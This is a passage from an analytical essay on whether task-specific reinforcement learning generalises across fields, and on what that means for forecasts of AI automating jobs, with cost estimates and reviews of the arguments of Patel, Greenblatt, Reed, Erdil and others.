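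*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports that explanation. Training a Qwen model on mathematics with correct scoring raised its accuracy on a standard test by 29.1 points, and training it with random scores still raised accuracy by 21.4 points. Random scores contain no information about mathematics, so most of that gain must come from the model making better use of habits it already had, such as working through a problem in code. Random scoring mostly failed to improve models from other families. Many transfer experiments use Qwen models, and some of the transfer they report may have the same cause.

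Tests on agents give conflicting results on whether training on some tasks improves performance on others. DeepSeek had a fine-tuned version of V3.2 practise only on artificial general tasks like the trip planner. Its scores rose substantially on three tests of tool use whose tools had not appeared in its training. An earlier DeepSeek model that had practised only programming and web search did not improve on those tests. Xiaomi, by contrast, claims in its MiMo report that practice in about 120,000 programming environments also improved other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Xiaomi used several times as many programming tasks as DeepSeek, which could explain the difference, but neither company varied the number of tasks and the field separately.

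People who sell training environments are cautious about how far training generalises. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies training data, said that some generalisation happens but has "fundamental limitations" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Both companies would sell fewer environments if training on one kind of task were enough for everything.

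In these experiments, reinforcement learning therefore transfers better than fine-tuning on solutions, though mostly to related tasks or to skills that pretraining had already built. This gives Ngo's fourth premise some support, but it doesn't yet show that practice on data-rich tasks can prepare a model for something as different as running a company.

### Scores that rise together

Another way to look for general ability is to compare many finished models. If a model that is good at science questions is usually also good at programming, one underlying quantity might explain both. In the simplest version of this idea,

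score of model *m* on test *b* ≈ *a_b* + *w_b* · *g_m*

where *a_b* is the average score on the test, *g_m* is the model's general ability and *w_b* is how strongly the test depends on it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that one such factor explained about 80% of the variation between pretrained models on standard tests, and that three factors explained about 97%. Ilić (2023) reported 85% for a single factor across 1,232 models from a public leaderboard, though many of these were variants of one another.

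These models predate the large-scale use of RL environments, so the common factor can't have come from that training. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analysed newer models and again found one dominant factor. A second factor distinguished models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at mathematics and images, a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude. Kourabi and Patel describe Anthropic as focused on programming, so the second factor may partly reflect what developers choose to train on.

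In Upstage's comparison of six models, scores on software repair correlate strongly with scores on science questions (0.82) but only weakly with scores on competition mathematics (0.23). Solar Open 2 and Cohere's Command A+ are almost equal in mathematics, with 95.7 and 96.0, but they score 70.4 and 14.4 on software repair. Six models are far too few for a reliable correlation, but a gap of 56 points is hard to explain if one general ability determines both skills.

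In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR compared AI models' time horizons across fields. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The best models' horizons differed between fields by a factor of more than 100. They were an hour or more in many tests of reasoning and programming, but only about two minutes in operating a computer through its screen. Horizons in most of these fields were nevertheless growing quickly. Models have improved a great deal since, so the lengths are out of date, but the comparison shows that skills can improve together and remain very unequal.

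Even a perfect correlation wouldn't prove transfer. Suppose a developer releases five models, and before each release adds 10,000 mathematics tasks and 10,000 office tasks. Each batch raises the score in its own field by 10 points and doesn't affect the other. The two scores have a correlation of 1, with no transfer. Suppose a second developer adds only mathematics tasks, and each batch raises mathematics by 10 points and office work by 5. The correlation is again 1, but all the improvement in office work comes from transfer. To tell the two developers apart, an outsider would have to know what they trained on.

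Pretraining raises the same problem, because a larger model usually learns from more text about every subject. Its knowledge of chemistry and law may therefore improve together even if learning one does not help it learn the other.

### What outsiders cannot know

Developers have commercial reasons for secrecy. Barber and Denain report that an environment costs four or five times as much if the seller agrees to supply it exclusively, and a developer that pays that much is unlikely to want to tell competitors what it bought. Upstage explains its office tasks at length but does not give the composition of the data for its first two post-training stages. Even the companies that build environments often don't know whether a customer uses their products for reinforcement learning, worked examples or testing.

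When a model's score on freelance projects jumps between releases, outsiders can't tell whether the developer bought thousands of similar projects to train it on. Even if the developer promises that no test questions were in the training data, the model could have practised on close imitations.

If developers published a list of their training environments by field, with dates, numbers of tasks and the computation spent on each, outsiders could check whether a model also improves in fields the environments don't cover. The comparison would be imperfect, because developers choose the fields where they expect this training to work.

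An experiment that leaves out one field would be more convincing. The developer would train one copy of a model on every environment and another on everything except, say, office work, with the same total amount of practice. If *B* is the score on office work before reinforcement learning, *F* the score after practising everything and *L* the score with office work left out, the share of the improvement that doesn't require direct practice is

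(*L* − *B*)/(*F* − *B*)

With *B* = 20 and *F* = 70, a score of *L* = 60 would give a share of 80%, and *L* = 25 would give 10%. The share would depend on where the developer draws the boundary around office work, and it would leave out what the model had learned about offices in pretraining. The experiment is expensive for a frontier model, but a developer could run it on a smaller one.

A test of Ngo's claim about broad jobs should leave business out of the model's training. A model that had never practised pricing, purchasing or managing staff could run a real shop, and its results could be compared with those of a model that had. If it did nearly as well, that would support his fourth premise much more strongly than any score published so far.

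## What forecasters infer about the order and speed of automation

If developers have to train an AI on every task, the order in which work is automated will depend largely on data and money. Tasks that many people do in the same way will be automated first, and tasks that differ from one workplace to the next may take decades. If an AI can instead learn new work about as easily as a person can, one system could start on thousands of occupations within a few years. Forecasters who expect such an AI to arrive soon have to explain why developers spend so much on task-specific training, while those who think that training will be enough have to show that somebody can afford to do it for every task.

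### Skills that a good learner wouldn't rehearse

Patel argues that rehearsal would be pointless for a model that learns on the job, and *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives an example. At a dinner, a biologist said her recent work had involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook deep learning problem, so developers could easily train a model for it.

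Patel thinks this misses why people are worth employing. A developer could train a system to recognise macrophages, but this laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and its next small task will be just as specific. A separate training process for each task wouldn't be worth building, whereas a person can learn from a few corrections. Each task is narrow and has little data, like the very rare disease, and a job contains a great many such tasks.

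He makes a similar point about robots. People quickly learn to operate today's robots by remote control, so the hardware can already do useful work. An AI that learned as people do would solve most of robotics. Since no such AI exists, developers have to go into a thousand homes to record people picking up dishes and folding laundry.

One reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every customer's copy learn it. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but he thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. Another reply is that developers only need to build an AI researcher, which will then work out how to improve AI's ability to learn. Patel doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn could do that. He adds that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's PowerPoint skills, so developers who teach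 models PowerPoint must expect those models to go on learning poorly.

That last inference is weak, because a company that expects a much better learner in five years still needs customers this year, including those who want AI to make slides. Patel himself expects human-like AGI within a decade or two, and thinks that learning on the job at a human level may take another five to ten years.

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) gives Patel some support from recent history. Forecasters usually credit better algorithms with whatever progress extra computation can't explain. Millidge thinks much of that progress came from better data, though he writes from experience in the field and offers little detailed evidence. Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, and he argues that this is mainly because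 its data resemble the tasks people test it on. He thinks covering every human skill in this way would be extremely slow and expensive, and the need to do so moved him slightly towards expecting AGI later.

Readers disputed how much the evidence supports him. One pointed to a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which traced a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency to specific changes in algorithms, out of an estimated 22,000-fold total. That leaves a factor of only about three for everything else. But the study measured how well models predict text, and better data probably matters more for performance on particular tasks than for predicting text.

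### A pipeline for missing skills

Another reader set out the opposite hypothesis in the comments on Millidge's post. AI companies find valuable skills that their models lack, build training data and environments for them, and include these data and environments in the next large training run. By repeating this, a company might automate most jobs within about a decade, even if its models never learn as efficiently as people.

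The commenter gave three reasons why automation could go faster. Models already improve at some things that developers haven't trained them on, such as playing Pokémon, so each new skill may need less training than the last. AI is also taking over parts of the pipeline. And if current methods aren't enough, AI that speeds up research could help people find better ones. The commenter gave this hypothesis "substantial weight" without claiming it was more likely than Millidge's.

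On this view, the company's staff, data suppliers and models together learn quickly. People don't care whether the AI that does their accounts learned the job the way a person would. So Patel and Millidge could be right about how models learn and still be wrong about how soon AI takes over most work. The Pokémon example is hard to check, though, because developers keep their training data secret.

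A third reader objected that a project is more than a set of tasks. This reader expected that by 2030 AI would have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people one to three years, and an 80% chance of completing those that take one to three months, but would still not replace managers. The objection is similar to Ngo's reply to Drexler about the essay he couldn't divide into parts. A pipeline that adds skills one at a time may leave out the ability to decide what needs doing.

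On an intermediate view, developers can train a model in any skill they choose, but each skill takes expertise, money and computing time, so they can't train it in every one. AI could then be superhuman at the tasks developers had trained it to do and mediocre at similar ones. A general model might pass work to specialist models, much as in Drexler's collection of services. The size of the market for a task would then matter more to a forecaster than the task's difficulty.

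### What it would cost to train every task

The commenter who described the pipeline wanted to know how much it would cost to give every major job the treatment that mathematics and programming now get. Nobody has published a good answer, but a rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let *T* be the number of tasks in the economy, *c* the cost of one RL environment, and *E* the number of environments that teach the general form of a task. Each task also has *V* local variants, and each variant needs *e* further environments. The total cost is

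*T* · *c* · (*E* + *V* · *e*)

All the inputs here are assumptions. The calculation sets *T* at 20,000, a round number meant to be of the same order as the number of job tasks listed in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. It sets *E* at 100, *e* at 10 and *c* at $1,000, which is within the range that developers reportedly pay.

Teaching the general form of every task then takes 2 million environments and costs $2 billion. Computing would add $4.8 billion at Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per environment. The 2025 post from Redwood Research considers prices from $100 to $10,000 per environment, at which the environments would cost from $200 million to $20 billion. A large AI company could afford most of that range. The table adds the local variants and leaves out the cost of computing.

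| Assumed local variants per task | General training | Local training | Local share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 billion | $0 | 0% |
| 10 | $2 billion | $2 billion | 50% |
| 100 | $2 billion | $20 billion | 91% |
| 1,000 | $2 billion | $200 billion | 99% |
| 10,000 | $2 billion | $2,000 billion | 99.9% |

Local training costs more than general training when a task has more than *E*/*e* variants, which is only ten here. If ten thousand workplaces each did a task in their own way, local training would cost a thousand times as much as general training.

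Even $2 trillion might be worth paying, since Patel puts the wages of the world's knowledge workers at tens of trillions of dollars a year, but no single buyer makes that decision. The biologist's laboratory would have to pay $10,000 for ten environments based on its own slides. If she spends 20 hours a year on the task and her time costs $60 an hour (both assumed), automating it would save $1,200 a year. The laboratory would need more than eight years to recover its money, and by then it would probably have changed how it prepares slides. A company with 50 people doing the same task would recover the cost in two months.

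The total is very sensitive to *e* and *c*. If a model can learn the laboratory's habits from a few labelled pictures in its instructions, *e* is zero and the local cost almost disappears. If AI can build environments for $10 each, 10,000 variants of every task would cost about $20 billion. Patel's argument holds only if *e* stays high, and the pipeline becomes much more plausible if *c* falls. Redwood Research expected AI's contribution to building environments to grow gradually, with no sudden point at which it could take over the work.

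The calculation leaves out anything that developers can't turn into an environment at all. A thousand dollars is enough for a spreadsheet exercise with a scoring rule, but not for a realistic simulation of a merger. Environments for the broadest jobs could cost far more, or might be impossible to build.

### Forecasting from the difficulty of a task

Erdil would start a forecast from how difficult a task is rather than from what AI can do now. He looks at how much data developers can get, how expensive it is to score attempts, and what resources the human brain uses. He estimates that an AI could match the brain at a cognitive task with about 10¹⁵ operations a second to run, 10²⁴ operations to train, as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, and a good enough learning algorithm. In March 2025 he thought that, for most tasks, developers lacked only the algorithm.

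Erdil estimates when developers might find the algorithm by comparing their research with evolution. He puts the total computation used so far at 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations and the upper limit on what discovery would need at 10⁴⁵. He assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between the two. If the total used grows 1,000-fold by 2030, it will cover three more factors of ten. The chance of finding the algorithm by then is 20% starting from 10³⁰ (three out of 15) and 16% starting from 10²⁶ (three out of 19). Erdil halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model, then says the real chance should be significantly above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

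The percentage depends heavily on the assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely, and there is little evidence for that. Erdil's reasoning about the order of automation is more useful. He expects AI to reach human level first where it has the greatest advantage in data and the brain has the smallest advantage in algorithms. Evolution selected strongly for seeing and moving well, but only weakly for scientific ability. Erdil therefore expects scientific work to be more exposed to AI than forecasts based on current language models suggest.

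Ngo put scientists who reshape their fields, along with CEOs, among the broad jobs that would need generalisation. Erdil's approach could imply different timing for the two. A CEO spends much of the day judging and persuading people, which evolution probably made humans good at. If so, that part of the job might take longer to automate than scientific reasoning, even if the two jobs are equally broad.

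### Whether automating AI research brings the rest

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks developers can avoid training AI for every job by first training it to do AI research. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 debate with Dwarkesh Patel, he says he expects full automation of AI research and development around 2030 or 2031. His median date for AI that outperforms people at every job, including jobs it has to learn as it goes, is around 2033. He expects such AI to arrive within about a year of AI research and development being fully automated. His two median dates are further apart than that, which can happen when a few slow scenarios involve a very long wait.

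Much of AI research suits task-specific training, because a small experiment can have a checkable outcome. For instance, a model can practise reducing the time it takes to train a tiny language model to a fixed level of accuracy. It can measure its partial progress, which is often impossible with a mathematical proof, and separate improvements usually add up. Greenblatt thinks the hardest part to practise is making decisions about very large experiments, because a company can run only a few of them.

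Greenblatt and Patel disagree about where recent progress came from. Patel credits the industry that turns experts' judgement into training environments and worked examples, and cites a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize. Greenblatt says environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better what to build and use AI to build it. He doubts that removing the last two doublings of expert data would make much difference to AI research, and guesses that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel replies that a small share of spending can still be essential, since oil is only 1.5% of GDP but the economy would stop without it.

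Patel is right that a small share of spending can still be essential, but that doesn't show that experts were the limiting factor. A developer may need some expert data and gain little from more. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are running an experiment that could help, training each year's best algorithms since 2019 on 2026 data, and today's best algorithms on each year's data. Greenblatt warns that "data" covers two different things. An AI could research better ways to filter web text by itself, but recording a surgeon's judgement requires a surgeon.

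For jobs outside AI research, Greenblatt relies on transfer. He would train a model in a huge variety of environments that require it to work out what is going on, learn from feedback and manage limited resources. He thinks such a model could then learn to be an engineer at the chipmaker TSMC while working there, without having practised TSMC's work. This is Ngo's fourth premise applied to modern training. Greenblatt's evidence is that models have become much better at learning how large programs work. By his estimate, after an hour with a complicated program, a model can understand it about as well as a person who has spent a few weeks on it, but not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years.

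Patel doubts that this kind of skill carries over to persuading a president or making Google more profitable. Greenblatt concedes that transfer will be uneven, but says AI could transform the world without such transfer. Systems that were extremely good at designing chips, robots and factories could rebuild much of the economy even if they were still bad at politics. In that case, AI would change the world enormously before it had automated Ngo's broad jobs.

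Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, denies that automating AI research would quickly produce general superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed's examples of what an isolated data centre of brilliant AIs could not do include managing a Fortune 500 company. His argument runs as follows:

1. An AI needs practice to become good at most things.

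2. AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. The internet has plenty of advice about raising money for a start-up, but hardly any record of the steps people took to do it.

3. A more efficient learner doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist.

4. Simulation can't fill the gap, because AIs can't tell whether they are improving at a task they don't yet understand, and because customers and rivals reveal their preferences only by acting on them.

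Conclusion: AI will have to learn most work by doing it in the real economy, which takes time and money.

Reed likens training a model on text about a task to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He also thinks AI researchers in a data centre would need a varied set of real problems to test which method of learning on the job works best. If he's right, companies and governments with good records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise, and AI companies may take over industries one at a time.

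The third step is too strong. People also start new jobs without a record of how to do them, and they learn from their first weeks of experience. A very efficient learner would still have to get that experience, as Reed says, but it might need weeks of it rather than decades.

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, develops this reply. It argues that learning algorithms carry over to new fields much better than trained networks do, citing AlphaZero's algorithm and the human ability to learn as examples. Forethought therefore expects automated AI researchers to find a learning algorithm that works well outside the digital tasks they developed it on. These researchers could test it first on unfamiliar software, then on a few real jobs.

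The new algorithm would still need data about real jobs. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, this would yield about 300 years of experience per occupation. It expects skills specific to one role to take longer to learn, because the AI would have to shadow the person doing the job, and some companies may refuse to share their data. It still guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a rapid, AI-driven improvement in AI software. But it accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, which such an improvement depends on.

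Forethought's distinction between a trained network and the algorithm that trains it answers part of Reed's case well. AlphaZero is a weak example of it, though, because its algorithm needed millions of games each time. The recordings would be more useful for some jobs than for others. A thousand CEOs could supply 300 years of meetings in four months, but no recording would show how a decision turned out more than four months later.

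### How earlier expectations have fared

Erdil's case against extrapolation rests largely on forecasts that failed. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules, but neural networks soon learned tasks that nobody knew how to specify. Economists then described AI as a cheap source of predictions, but it soon began to write and draw. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's abilities included neither programming nor mathematics.

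Erdil's most recent criticism is of a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started with the roughly 20% of work exposed to language models and assumed that automating 23% of it would be worth the cost. This leaves 4.6% of work, with cost savings of about 15% on each task. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for slightly better versions of the models available at the time, but not for AI that gains new abilities over the decade. Eight years of the decade remain, so Acemoglu's estimate could still turn out to be right.

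These failures don't show that Erdil's own method works. He picked examples that suit his argument, and it is too early to judge the best-known forecast of the kind he prefers. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 by combining an estimate of the brain's computing power with the trend in computer hardware.

Forecasters have also expected too much. Patel writes that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, and he concluded that jobs involve more than he had realised. The Redwood Research post reports excessive optimism about faster-than-usual progress at the start of 2025. It argues that better environments were already part of the existing trend, so forecasters shouldn't predict an extra jump because of them.

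Ngo's record is mixed. He was right that task-specific training would produce safer-than-human driving first, at least within mapped cities. But in 2020 he said he would be surprised if a language model became good at code and mathematics before there was an agentic AGI, meaning a general system that pursues goals in the world. General models have since become very good at code and mathematics, but none has yet run a business as well as a good human manager. These models differ from the language models of 2020 because they learned through reinforcement learning as well as from text, but they still count against his expectation.

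His first premise supported the opposite conclusion, since code and mathematics have plenty of data and can be scored easily and reliably. He may have assumed that a single model good at both would need the same general abilities as an agent that can run a company.
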